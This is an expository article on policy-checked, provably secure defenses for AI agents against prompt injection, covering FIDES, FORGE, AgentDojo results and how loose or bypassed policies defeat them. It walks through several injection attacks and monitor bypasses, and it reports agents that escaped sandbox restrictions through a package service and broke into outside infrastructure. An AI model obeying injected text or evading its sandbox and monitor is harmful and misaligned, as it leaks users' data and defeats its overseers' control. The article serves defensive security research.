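# Writing the security policies that provable defenses for AI agents depend on

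## What a proof about an agent promises and what it takes as given

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that carries out a user's task by calling tools, which are functions for reading data or acting, such as reading an inbox or sending an email. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Since about 2024, several research groups have built defenses that come with a proof. In these systems, a program outside the model checks each tool call against a policy, a written set of rules for which calls and data flows are allowed, and refuses calls that break it. The proof holds no matter what the model reads or tries to do, but it does not establish that the policy forbids the right things.

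Suppose an office assistant can read its user's inbox, files and contacts, and can send email. The user asks it to summarise recent mail on Project X and send the summary to her manager. One message in the inbox, from an outsider, tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to the outsider's address. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) open *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* with nearly the same scenario. Their system, FIDES, comes from Microsoft, which announced its release as part of the company's Agent Framework in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

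### Why the check sits outside the model

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from the user. It may then fetch documents from a database, and it may reason about a plan. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The surrounding software executes the call. The result goes into the model's context, the text the model reads when it writes the next call, and the loop starts over.

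Markers distinguish the user's request from the tool results, but the model still processes everything in its context as a single sequence. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of separation. When the assistant in the example decides whom to write to, the outsider's sentence is in the same sequence as the user's request.

The first defenses tried to get the model, or a second model beside it, to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defenses, most of which had reported near-zero attack success. Against most of the twelve, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Attackers can also succeed by repeating their attempts. In a test of coding agents that Narisetty and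 colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, attack success rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues work for a security vendor and their paper has not been peer reviewed, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) also cites the result of Nasr and colleagues as evidence that these defenses fail against adapted attacks.

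Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into form fields. Programmers solved it by fixing each query's structure before adding the user's input, so that the input can never act as a command. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser separate commands from data in this way, so Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation has to come from outside the model.

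An agent's model only writes text that requests a call, and an ordinary program runs or rejects the call. That program is a natural place to enforce the policy. A component there that allows or denies each call according to the policy is called a reference monitor, a term security engineers have used since the 1970s. It must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. With a monitor in place, the designer can treat the model as hijacked and assume it proposes whatever calls the attacker wants. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

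### Labels and how they combine

A monitor that checks only a tool's name and arguments can enforce a rule like "no email outside the company", but such rules are too crude for the assistant. Emailing the manager a page of text is fine if the text summarises Project X but a breach if it reproduces a colleague's medical letter, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two by reading them. So these systems label each piece of data with how far to trust it and who may read it.

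In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. The labels are ordered by a relation written ⊑ and read "may flow to". Public ⊑ secret, because public data may go anywhere secret data may go, but sending secret data to a public destination is a leak. Likewise, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because a trusted value can be used wherever an untrusted one is accepted, but an untrusted value can cause harm where a trusted one is required. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label at or above both. For example, a summary of ten trusted emails and one untrusted email is untrusted.

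Offices need finer labels than "public" and "secret", so a label can instead list the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Sets of readers combine by intersection, and a smaller set is a stricter label. A label can also track trust by listing the people who may have written the data. These sets combine by union, since everyone who wrote part of the sources may have shaped the result.

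Costa and colleagues take the permitted readers of an email to be its sender and its recipients. Suppose Ana and Ben have each written separately to the user about Project X, and the user wants to send a summary of both messages to their manager. Only the user and Ana may read the first message, and only the user and Ben may read the second. The summary may be read only by people permitted to read both, which leaves the user and excludes the manager. The labels are correct, but the policy has to specify whether the user's request should override them.

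### Noninterference, and why a useful agent violates it

The classical definition of security for labelled data is noninterference: what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets. Write *a* for whatever the attacker sends in, *s* and *s′* for any two values of the secret data, and view for everything the attacker can observe. Then noninterference requires

view(*a*, *s*) = view(*a*, *s′*)  for all *a*, *s* and *s′*.

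There is a counterpart for trust, in which nothing that ought to be trustworthy depends on untrusted input.

A useful agent violates noninterference on purpose. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that sends the user's free times to anyone who emails a meeting request. The assistant is meant to reveal something about the user's calendar to the sender, which noninterference forbids. The Project X assistant violates it too, since the manager observes the outgoing mail and is supposed to learn what the inbox contains. Costa and colleagues think that enforcing noninterference in an agent would essentially mean barring any tool that may write public data from running after any tool that may read secret data.

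The usual fix is to permit named exceptions. A permitted release of confidential data is a declassification, and a permitted use of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose is an endorsement. Someone has to write these exceptions down. Dongol objects that this must be done again for each task, and proposes comparing the agent with a copy that never obeys untrusted text. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a machine-checked proof of a version of noninterference for every program in a small language for agents, including programs that generate and run code. The language makes endorsements visible by giving them an explicit construct. Using it weakens the guarantee about trust but not the one about confidentiality. The theorem does not determine where in a program an endorsement belongs.

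### How FIDES runs a task

FIDES has a planning loop and a planner. The loop is a short program that handles all contact with the model, the tools and the user. At each turn, it passes the latest message to the planner, which returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish and reply to the user.

The loop also carries labels through all of this. The system prompt and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. When the loop queries the model, the answer gets the join of the labels of everything in the prompt, because nobody can tell which part of the prompt influenced the answer. When the loop calls a tool, the result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all stored data the tool may read. Any data the tool may write gets the same label. These rules deliberately err toward labels that are too strict.

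With a simple planner, untrusted text enters the context when the assistant reads the inbox, and every call the model proposes after that is untrusted. A policy that allows only trusted calls to send email then blocks the summary as well as the attack.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the model. If a tool result carries a stricter label than the current context, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For the Project X task the run goes roughly like this:

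1. The model asks to read the recent mail. The messages come back as variables, so the outsider's sentence never enters the context.
2. The model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the contents of those variables. The quarantined model has no tools. Its answer goes into a new variable with the combined label of the messages.
3. The model looks up the manager's address in the contacts.
4. The model proposes an email to that address with the summary variable as the body. The planner swaps the variable's name for its contents, which keep their own label, and passes the call to the loop.
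5. The loop checks the call against the policy and runs it only if it passes.

At step 4 the call is trusted because no untrusted text helped choose it. The body is untrusted, and the address is trusted if somebody has labelled the contacts as trusted. The outsider's message can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an empty one, but it cannot make the planning model write to someone else.

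Some tasks require the model to use information from untrusted data, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the answer's label. A policy may then let the answer influence an action, on the grounds that one bit is too little to carry an injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for the check at step 5. The first allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. The Project X email would fail the first rule because its body is untrusted, and it would fail the second with the mail from Ana and Ben.

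### What the guarantee says, and what goes into it

One part of the guarantee follows directly from the loop, which runs no call that has failed the check:

For every model behaviour and every attacker input, each call that the agent executes satisfies policy *P*.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was trained or how clever the injection is. Security researchers call this a safety property, meaning that some bad event, here a call that violates *P*, never happens, and a monitor can verify this one step at a time. But the proof assumes *P*. It also assumes the initial labels, because *P* is a condition on labels and the loop gets the first label of every email, file and contact from outside. If someone marks the contacts as trusted and an outsider can add an entry to them, every executed call still satisfies *P*, including calls that use the outsider's entry.

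The other part concerns what happens to secret data, and its property is explicit secrecy. For the fixed sequence of steps that a run takes, explicit secrecy requires that the sequence have the same public effect on any two data stores with the same public contents. This rules out copying a secret into a public place, but an attacker can still learn a secret from which steps the agent took. Garby and colleagues describe an injected instruction that emails the word "rich!" to the attacker if an account balance exceeds a threshold. The attacker learns something about the balance even though the message contains none of its digits. Costa and colleagues accept this gap so that the agent can still do its work, and they also leave timing and similar side channels outside their model.

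FIDES's designers claim that it provides explicit secrecy combined with safety, which they think is enough to stop most practical injections. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its particular loop, but the designers argue in their 2025 paper that noninterference would be too restrictive, and they claim only the weaker property. The paper defines that property formally but contains no numbered theorem stating that the loop has it.

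### The results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It plants attackers' instructions in the data that the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues count 629 security cases created this way. In each case, a program checks whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

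Costa and colleagues ran several planners on it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after they corrected the benchmark's verdicts by hand, and the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The "Variable Passing" planner hides the untrusted parts of tool results in variables, as FIDES does, but cannot look inside them.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
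|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | on | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variable Passing | off | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 |
| FIDES | off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The FIDES paper reports that FIDES stops all the attacks "with appropriate policies", but that without policy checks all planners, including FIDES, allow practical attacks. The paper's counts contain one exception, Variable Passing, which allows no attacks even without the checks because its model never sees untrusted text. FIDES also hides untrusted data from its model, but with the checks off, 21 attacks still succeeded because the model was free to open an untrusted variable and continue.

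The zeros are the result of corrections made by hand. Before these, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Across all planners, some of the corrected cases were calls that the benchmark counted even though the monitor had blocked them. Others were attacks that only changed the text of an answer, for example by making the agent recommend a particular place to visit, which the FIDES guarantee does not cover. The rest were attacks that the policy allowed, such as an injected instruction to create a calendar event without participants. The agent did what the attacker asked, but Costa and colleagues did not count it as an injection because no information leaked. That is defensible, but it makes the zero partly a count of policy violations, which the guarantee already rules out.

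The labels were also based on knowledge of the attacks. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets. They say they did this to get a clear baseline. A company that deploys an agent has no list of where the attacks will come from.

For the policy, Costa and colleagues chose one of three rules for each of 27 tools, and these rules are looser than the two basic ones. The test for trust checks the call but ignores its arguments, so the summary of untrusted mail can go out. The rule for sending email allows a message if the call is trusted, or if the recipients may read the contents and the message has no untrusted link. Under this rule the Project X summary reaches the manager despite the labels on Ana's and Ben's mail. The rule would also let a summary go to the wrong person. If the assistant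 used the quarantined model to find the manager's address in the emails, instead of looking in the contacts, the outsider could supply the address and the call would still pass. Elsewhere in the paper, Costa and colleagues describe a stricter rule that also requires a trusted recipient. The loop would enforce either rule equally well.

Narisetty and colleagues complain that defenses of this type have mostly been tested against fixed sets of attacks, and the FIDES evaluation used a single standard set. This hardly affects the claim that no executed call violates *P*, since that claim does not rest on the benchmark. But it leaves considerable doubt about whether *P* and the labels cover what an inventive attacker would target.

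With checks on, FIDES finishes about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and about 16 points more when both run on OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But an agent with this level of security still completes far fewer tasks than an unprotected one. Averaged over the four settings, o1 completes about 84% of tasks with the basic planner and no checks, and about 61% with FIDES and checks. Costa and colleagues call this loss modest, which seems to understate it.

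The model causes part of the loss by confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. A planner that has the rules can avoid some of this loss. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes one that learns each tool's policy from the tool's description, predicts which calls the monitor would block and plans around them. But Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that the system had worked as intended in most of them. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy forbids the payment the user asked for.

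## The parts of a policy that someone has to write

Enforcement software cannot work out whether an agent should follow an instruction in a file to make a payment. Whoever writes the policy has to decide that, often before knowing what the user will ask for. The five kinds of decision in an agent's policy are a label for each source of data, a description of what each tool reads and affects, rules for the sinks (the calls through which data leaves or has an effect), exceptions to those rules, and a default for anything the policy doesn't cover. Each kind requires different knowledge, and in most organisations no single person has all of it.

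### A policy for the office assistant

The assistant from the Project X example has three tools that read and one that sends. A complete policy for it fits on a page:

```
LABELS                            trust       who may read it
  system prompt, user's request   trusted     anyone
  contacts                        trusted     the user
  files only the user can edit    trusted     people with access to the file
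  all other files                 untrusted   people with access to the file
  email                           untrusted   user, sender and recipients

TOOLS
  read_inbox      reads email
  read_file       reads files
  find_contact    reads contacts
  send_email      sends subject, body and attachments
                  to every address in to, cc and bcc

RULES
  reading tools   always allowed
  send_email      allowed if both of these hold:
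    trust         the agent has read nothing untrusted during this task
    readers       every recipient may read everything the message draws on

EXCEPTIONS
  endorsement        after reading untrusted mail or files, the agent may
                     still send if every recipient is in the contacts
  declassification   a person whom the user's request names as a recipient
                     may read the user's mail for the length of this task

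DEFAULTS
  data without a label           untrusted, only the user may read it
  any call not covered above     refused
```

Together, the trust rule and the endorsement mean that after the agent has read untrusted mail, it may email only people in the user's contacts. We can call this the contacts rule. Mail counts as read once a tool has fetched it, even if the planner then hides it in a variable.

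When the user asks for the Project X summary, the agent has to read her mail, so the trust rule fails and the email can go out only if the endorsement allows it. The endorsement allows the manager because the manager is in the contacts. Only the user and Ana may read Ana's message, so the readers rule would still block the email, but the declassification applies because the user's request names the manager as the recipient. The outsider's address is not in the contacts, so the monitor blocks the agent from forwarding anything to it.

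Even this small policy depends on information it doesn't contain. The user wrote "my manager" without giving an address, so the monitor needs a reliable record of who her manager is. The monitor also can't distinguish a summary from a copy, so the declassification lets the manager receive any of the user's mail during the task, including mail unrelated to Project X.

### Labels for data sources

To label a source, the policy's author has to know who can write to it and who is supposed to read it. The people who run the source, such as a mail administrator or the owner of a shared folder, know this, but the developer who connects it to the agent often doesn't.

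Different parts of a message can need different labels. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address under DMARC, a standard for checking that a message comes from the domain it claims. They also note that outsiders cannot tamper with some system-generated timestamps. So a policy author could trust the sender's address and the time of an email while distrusting its subject and body. FIDES allows this because a label can cover a whole tool result or a single field. In their tests, the researchers labelled fields only one level deep, so everything inside a nested record got the same label.

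The readers of a piece of data are harder to identify than its writers. Costa and colleagues concede that people may have shared an email beyond its sender and recipients, so a label that lists only the sender and recipients errs on the strict side. A mailing list among the recipients creates the opposite problem, because whoever writes the policy may not know who is on it.

Source labels are the weakest part of a policy because the software computes every other label from them, and no later check will detect an error in them. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of these first labels the trusted base of the whole approach. They found it under-specified in every system they surveyed, and they expect deployments to fail there. They base this forecast on reading designs and don't report any failed deployments, but the structure of the problem alone makes it seem right to me.

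Users can also break the labels. Narisetty and colleagues, following the programmer Simon Willison, describe a user whom an attacker tricks into pasting untrusted text into her request. The office policy then labels the attacker's words as trusted. The agent has read nothing labelled untrusted, so it may write to anyone. The declassification also applies, because an address in the pasted text counts as one named in the user's request. Labelling all requests as untrusted would not help, since the agent would then have no trusted instructions. An interface could label pasted text separately, but people also paste their own notes.

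Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after running it through a prompt-injection classifier. This saves someone the work of labelling, but the guarantee then depends on the kind of detector that adapted attacks have repeatedly beaten. Costa and colleagues themselves warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

### What each tool reads and affects

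To label results and stored data, FIDES needs two lists for every tool: the stored data the tool may read and the stored data it may change. Suppose the policy's author forgets that a file search also covers a folder where outsiders upload documents, and so leaves the folder off the read list. If the call, its arguments and everything on that list are trusted, FIDES labels the result as trusted, although nobody decided to trust the folder.

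The developer of a tool is the best person to write these lists, but may not think of every effect. For example, a developer may overlook that a tool for reading web pages can also send data out. The site's server receives the address that the agent requests, and an attacker can have the agent put private data into that address. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor called FORGE and test it on AgentDojo, among other settings. They treat the benchmark's page-fetching tool as a sink. Once untrusted data has influenced the agent, the agent may fetch only addresses that come from the user's request or a trusted record, unless the user has asked it to browse and the address carries no data from the agent's context. Costa and colleagues list rules for 27 tools on the same benchmark, but not for this one.

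A description must also specify which arguments matter. If the entry for `send_email` left out the bcc field, the contacts rule would check only the visible recipients. Empty fields need handling too, because "every recipient is in the contacts" is true of a message with no recipients. Palumbo and colleagues found this gap in their own destination check and added a rule that refuses a call influenced by untrusted data if its destination field is empty.

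### Rules at the sinks

A rule at a sink has to reflect which harms the organisation wants to exclude and how much lost work it will accept in return. Security and compliance staff know which harms matter, and the people who do the work know how much of it they can lose. The rule's author also needs a language that can express it, and languages differ in what a rule can refer to. FIDES's published rules refer to the labels on the proposed call and its arguments. The contacts rule refers to an earlier event in the task, so the loop would have to keep a history. Costa and colleagues consider this a straightforward extension.

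FORGE keeps such a history as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to any later one that it may have influenced. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow from every message in the model's context. Authors write policies in Datalog, a language that originated in database research. For example:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
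```

This means the monitor refuses action *a* if *a* sends something outside the organisation, may have been influenced by untrusted data, and may draw on sensitive data. Further rules define an event as "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Evaluating such rules on a finite set of facts always terminates with a single answer, so the monitor always reaches a verdict.

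Palumbo and colleagues wrote two policies for an agent that can read files and send email. Each file has one of four classification levels, from unclassified to top secret, and each recipient has a clearance.

The multi-level security policy follows a model that Bell and LaPadula developed for military computers in 1973. The agent may read a file only if its own clearance is at least as high as the file's level, and may email a person only if that person's clearance is at least as high as the agent's. The second condition doesn't depend on what the message contains, so an agent with top-secret clearance can't send even a public document to a colleague cleared only for secret. If an injected instruction makes the agent email the merger plans to the wrong colleague, the policy allows it as long as that colleague has top-secret clearance.

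The "toxic flow" policy allows every read and every internal email. It blocks an email to an outsider only if the agent's context contains both untrusted and sensitive data. An agent that has read a top-secret file but nothing untrusted can therefore email that file to an outsider, so the policy does not stop the model from leaking data by mistake. The policy needs less labelling than multi-level security, which requires a level for every file and a clearance for every person. Under the toxic flow policy, each file only has to be marked for whether it is untrusted and whether it is sensitive.

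To test the attack, the researchers asked the agent to summarise a company's conflicts of interest. A file about the company contained a fake system update telling the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". In a separate harmless task, the agent emailed a summary of an internal report to a colleague with sufficient clearance. The researchers ran the agent on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with five trials per configuration.

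| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Calls blocked in the five attack trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, prompt forbids leaks | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | none |
| Multi-level security, agent cleared for top secret | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 9 emails |
| Multi-level security, agent cleared for secret | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 9 file listings, 2 emails |
| Toxic flow | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 emails |

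These zeros follow from the rules, so having only five trials matters less than it would for a probabilistic defense. Outsiders count as unclassified, so under multi-level security neither agent could have emailed one for any reason. The test confirms that FORGE applies the rules it is given. It is much weaker evidence about whether the rules suit an office, because it included no legitimate emails to outsiders, which both policies would hinder.

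### Exceptions

Exceptions are the hardest part to write in advance. A declassification depends on what the user wants, which the user knows, and on whether the owner of the data would agree, which someone like Ana knows. A static policy is fixed before any task is known, so whoever writes it knows neither and has to guess at a general pattern.

The pattern greatly affects how useful the agent is. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on AgentDojo with the same monitor and the same GPT-4o agent. One used FIDES-style labels and blocked consequential calls once untrusted content was in the context. The other, which they call a provenance policy, had similar constraints but exempted actions that follow from the user's request or from trusted records. They tested each configuration five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In all three rows below, the software also repeated the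 user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES-style labels | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.2% |

The exemptions nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with no measurable loss of security on this benchmark. The attacks that still succeeded under both policies only changed the text of the agent's answer, which the monitor doesn't check. The test used AgentDojo's standard agent, without the planner that hides untrusted data in variables, so the 33.2% is not a score for FIDES itself.

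One rule in the provenance policy closely resembles the contacts rule. Once untrusted data has influenced a call that sends something out, every destination must appear in the user's request or in a trusted record, such as the operator's list of known destinations. Other exemptions were harder to write. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, her request contains no file name, so the name has to come from a listing that an attacker may have influenced. Palumbo and colleagues had the monitor find the largest file in the listing and check that it was the one the agent was about to delete. At first, their rule accepted a match with any listing in the context, which left two holes. After the agent deleted the right file, a fresh listing would make the next-largest file a valid target. A search that returned only the attacker's chosen file would also make that file count as the largest.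 They closed both holes by refusing the call if any listing in the context had a different largest file.

Some releases depend on the content of a message, which labels can't capture. In another FORGE deployment, a manager's assistant is allowed to learn from an employee's personal assistant when the employee is free, but not why he is busy. The policy calls a language model to check whether each reply reveals a reason. In Palumbo and colleagues' example, the check rejected a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and passed a second one that gave only times. They acknowledge that a missed reason would be a privacy breach, and that nobody has measured how often the check fails under attack. Another rule in the same deployment uses no model, but it releases project data to a client only if the record shows a vice president's approval, so a vice president has to respond first.

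Endorsing an answer because of its type can also be unsafe. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers through fixed lists of options to free text, and the policy author decides which types are safe to act on. Costa and colleagues give the example of a quarantined model choosing between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. A choice among three options carries less than two bits, but an attacker who wants the email forwarded only needs the model to pick that option. The policy author therefore has to consider what each option does as well as how many there are.

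Some systems ask the user to approve the call when it comes up, so that no one has to write the exception. Narisetty and colleagues object that users tire of approving calls, and that an attacker can then try to deceive the user instead of the monitor.

### Defaults

The operator who deploys the agent chooses the defaults, and needs to know how often new data and tools will arrive without anyone describing them. A strict default blocks work each time this happens, so the operator will face pressure to relax it. Under the office policy, for example, a calendar tool connected tomorrow will not run until someone adds it to the policy.

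In FORGE, a rule can allow an action or deny it, and a denial always wins. If no rule applies, the deployment's default decides. As published, the multi-level security policy contains only rules that allow, so it relies on a default of deny to block anything. The toxic-flow policy's only decision rule denies, so it needs a default of allow. If an operator swapped the two defaults, the multi-level security policy would block nothing and the toxic-flow policy would block everything.

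Missing facts have a similar effect, because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If nobody marks a file as untrusted, the toxic-flow policy treats it as harmless and allows the email. A rule that requires an approval refuses the call if nobody has recorded one. An author can use this behavior to prevent leaks by requiring someone to mark trusted files instead of untrusted ones, so that a forgotten mark blocks a task rather than allowing a leak.

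Narisetty and colleagues write that in the deployed version of FIDES, a label that someone forgets to set defaults to trusted. They cite the 2025 FIDES paper, which gives that default only for system and user messages, so their claim about the deployed version remains unconfirmed.

### How errors add up

Suppose that each tool's entry in a policy is right with probability 0.99, and that errors are independent. The 0.99 is an assumption for illustration. The chance that all *n* entries are right is then 0.99ⁿ:

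- For 28 tools it is about 75%, with 0.28 wrong entries expected.
- For 600 tools it is about 0.2%, with 6 wrong entries expected.

To reach 75% with 600 tools, the author could make only about one error in 2,100 entries. Entries that are too strict block legitimate work but don't endanger the guarantee. A single entry that is too loose is enough to endanger it, because a hijacked agent can propose whichever call the policy wrongly allows.

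Real errors are not independent, because one person may write many entries under the same misunderstanding or copy them from the same template. Costa and colleagues attached labels through wrapper functions around the tools, and some of these wrappers can serve many tools. Suppose the 28 tools fall into four groups of seven, and each group shares one wrapper that is right with probability 0.99. If only the wrappers can be wrong, the chance of a flawless policy rises to 96%, but each wrong wrapper affects seven tools.

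Entries that are correct on their own can also be wrong in combination. The label "trusted" on files that only the user can edit is correct until someone connects a tool that saves email attachments to the same folder. Strangers' text will then be labelled trusted unless the new tool's description mentions the folder, and the person who labelled the files may never hear about the tool. With 28 tools, there are 378 pairs that could interact like this, and with 600 there are 179,700.

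## How a wrong policy leaves the proof true and the agent unsafe

A wrong entry in a policy does not make the proof wrong, because no step of the proof depends on the entry being right. People often call the resulting guarantee "vacuous", but they use the word for three failures that need different remedies. The difference is easier to see with the theorem's assumptions written out:

If *A*, then every call that the agent executes satisfies *P*.

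*A* stands for whatever the proof assumes about the deployment, for example that every tool call passes through the monitor. *P* is the policy. The guarantee can fail its user in these ways:

- False premise: *A* does not hold where the agent runs, so the theorem does not apply there.
- Loose policy: *A* holds, but *P* permits the attack.
- Overstrict policy: *A* holds and *P* excludes the attack, but only because *P* excludes nearly everything.

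In each of these cases, the proven statement is true, but either the harm is still possible or the agent can do nothing useful.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains a theorem that every state the system reaches, in a run of any finite length, satisfies a set of safety axioms written by people. The proof is by induction on the length of the run. The starting state satisfies the axioms. At each later step, a solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, compares the proposed action with the axioms, and the system refuses the action if the two conflict, so the next state satisfies the axioms too. The theorem assumes that the monitor sees every action, but it assumes nothing about whether the axioms are good, so the same proof would work with weaker ones.

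### The three failures in one office

Suppose the office installs a scheduling add-on that gives the assistant a second way to send mail. The add-on sends invitations, which can contain free text, directly to the mail server. An injected instruction can now make the agent paste a confidential email into an invitation and send it to the outsider. By default, the monitor refuses any call the policy doesn't cover, but it can't refuse calls that bypass it. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to systems in which every call passes through the monitor, and this office's system no longer meets that condition.

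*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a similar incident at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had placed agents in separate sandboxes and restricted their direct network connections, but the agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. The agents used this service to get around the restrictions, communicate across runs and break into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof that the sandbox enforced its rules on direct connections would have been correct, but it would not have covered requests made by the package service.

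If the policy is loose, an attacker needs no such workaround. Suppose the user's mail program adds everyone who writes to her to her contacts. The outsider's address is then in the contacts as soon as his first message arrives, so the endorsement lets the agent write to him even after it has read untrusted mail. The readers rule still protects Ana's message, which he has no permission to read, but the declassification lifts that protection for anyone the user's request names as a recipient. The request names "my manager", and the monitor has to look up the manager's address somewhere. If the monitor uses the contacts, the outsider only has to write under the manager's name. The mail program then files his address under that name, and the policy accepts it as the manager's.

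The agent reads the mail, looks up the manager, finds the outsider's address and proposes to send the summary there. It can do this without obeying any injected instruction. The monitor checks the call before running it. The endorsement applies because the recipient is in the contacts, and the declassification applies because the recipient matches the person named in the request. The call satisfies *P*, so the outsider receives a summary of the Project X mail even though every line of the proof still holds.

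A policy can also be loose because it allows harmful combinations of calls, even if it checks each single call correctly. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested policies for agents' tools on 20 scenarios, of which 12 involved a single call and 8 a workflow of several calls. A policy written as ordinary program code decided all 20 correctly with its full set of rules. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations of calls, it still decided all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four harmful workflows. In their example of such a workflow, the agent queries a database and then updates a project on an outside service. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they send the database's records to that service. The researchers built the small set of scenarios themselves, so the results show that a policy can pass every test of single calls and still have this gap,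 but not how often real policies have it. Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness", even for the version of their policy written in formal logic.

Suppose the office learns of the leak and the administrator deletes both exceptions. The remaining trust rule stops the agent from sending any email once it has read untrusted mail. The agent then can't send a summary of the inbox to an outsider, but it can't send one to the manager either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents' permissions relate to trust, points out that an agent that does nothing is always safe in this sense.

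Real policies are rarely that strict, but they can come close on some kinds of work. With policy checks on, for example, the basic planner of Costa and colleagues let no attacks through but completed only a fifth of its Slack tasks. Detecting an overstrict policy therefore requires measuring completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

### Which of them a logician would call vacuous

In logic, "if *A* then *B*" is vacuously true when *A* is false. The theorem's "if" part is that every call passes through the monitor. That is false in the office with the scheduling add-on, so the theorem is true there whatever the agent does. It is still informative about offices where every call does pass through the monitor.

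An overstrict policy makes the guarantee vacuous in the second way, at least for the calls it blocks. "Every email sent after reading untrusted mail goes to a permitted recipient" is true because the agent sends no such emails. The statement "Every executed call satisfies *P*" is of little use, but it is not strictly vacuous, since the agent still executes calls that read mail and files.

A loose policy isn't vacuous. In the contacts example, the assumptions hold, an email goes out, and its recipient is in the contacts. The monitor would also have blocked an email to an address that had never written to the user. The problem is that the rule doesn't match what the office wanted. The theorem covers only the rule, so calling the guarantee vacuous would wrongly suggest a flaw in the logic that a better theorem prover might find.

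How a mistake should be classified can depend on how the theorem is stated. If the theorem had listed "only the user adds entries to the contacts" among its assumptions, the same leak would count as a case of a false premise. The outsider would still get the email, but the mail administrator would have a stated assumption to check.

### What vacuity detection can find

Researchers in model checking have long worked on automatic tests for vacuity. A model checker explores every state a model of a system can reach and tests whether a formula holds throughout. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold in a model and would still hold if they were made stronger. They credit Beer and colleagues with an efficient algorithm for a restricted set of formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending the method to more expressive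 ones.

A formula for the office assistant shows how the test works. Let *s* mean "the agent is sending an email after reading untrusted mail", and let *c* mean "every recipient of that email is in the contacts". Write G for "at every moment of every run". The contacts rule is then

G(*s* → *c*).

Suppose the model checker reports that G(*s* → *c*) holds. The vacuity test then replaces *c* with "false", the strongest possible condition, and runs the check again. The new formula, G(*s* → false), means that *s* never happens. If it also holds, the contacts rule held only because the agent never sent an email after reading untrusted mail, and the tool reports the first result as vacuous.

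The test catches the overstrict policy. Because the administrator has deleted the exceptions, *s* never happens, so both formulas hold and the tool raises an alarm. The test would miss a policy that blocks most work but not all of it, because the stronger formula fails if an email goes out in even one run. To catch those cases, an author can run a more specific check for each kind of task, such as whether the summary reaches the manager in any run.

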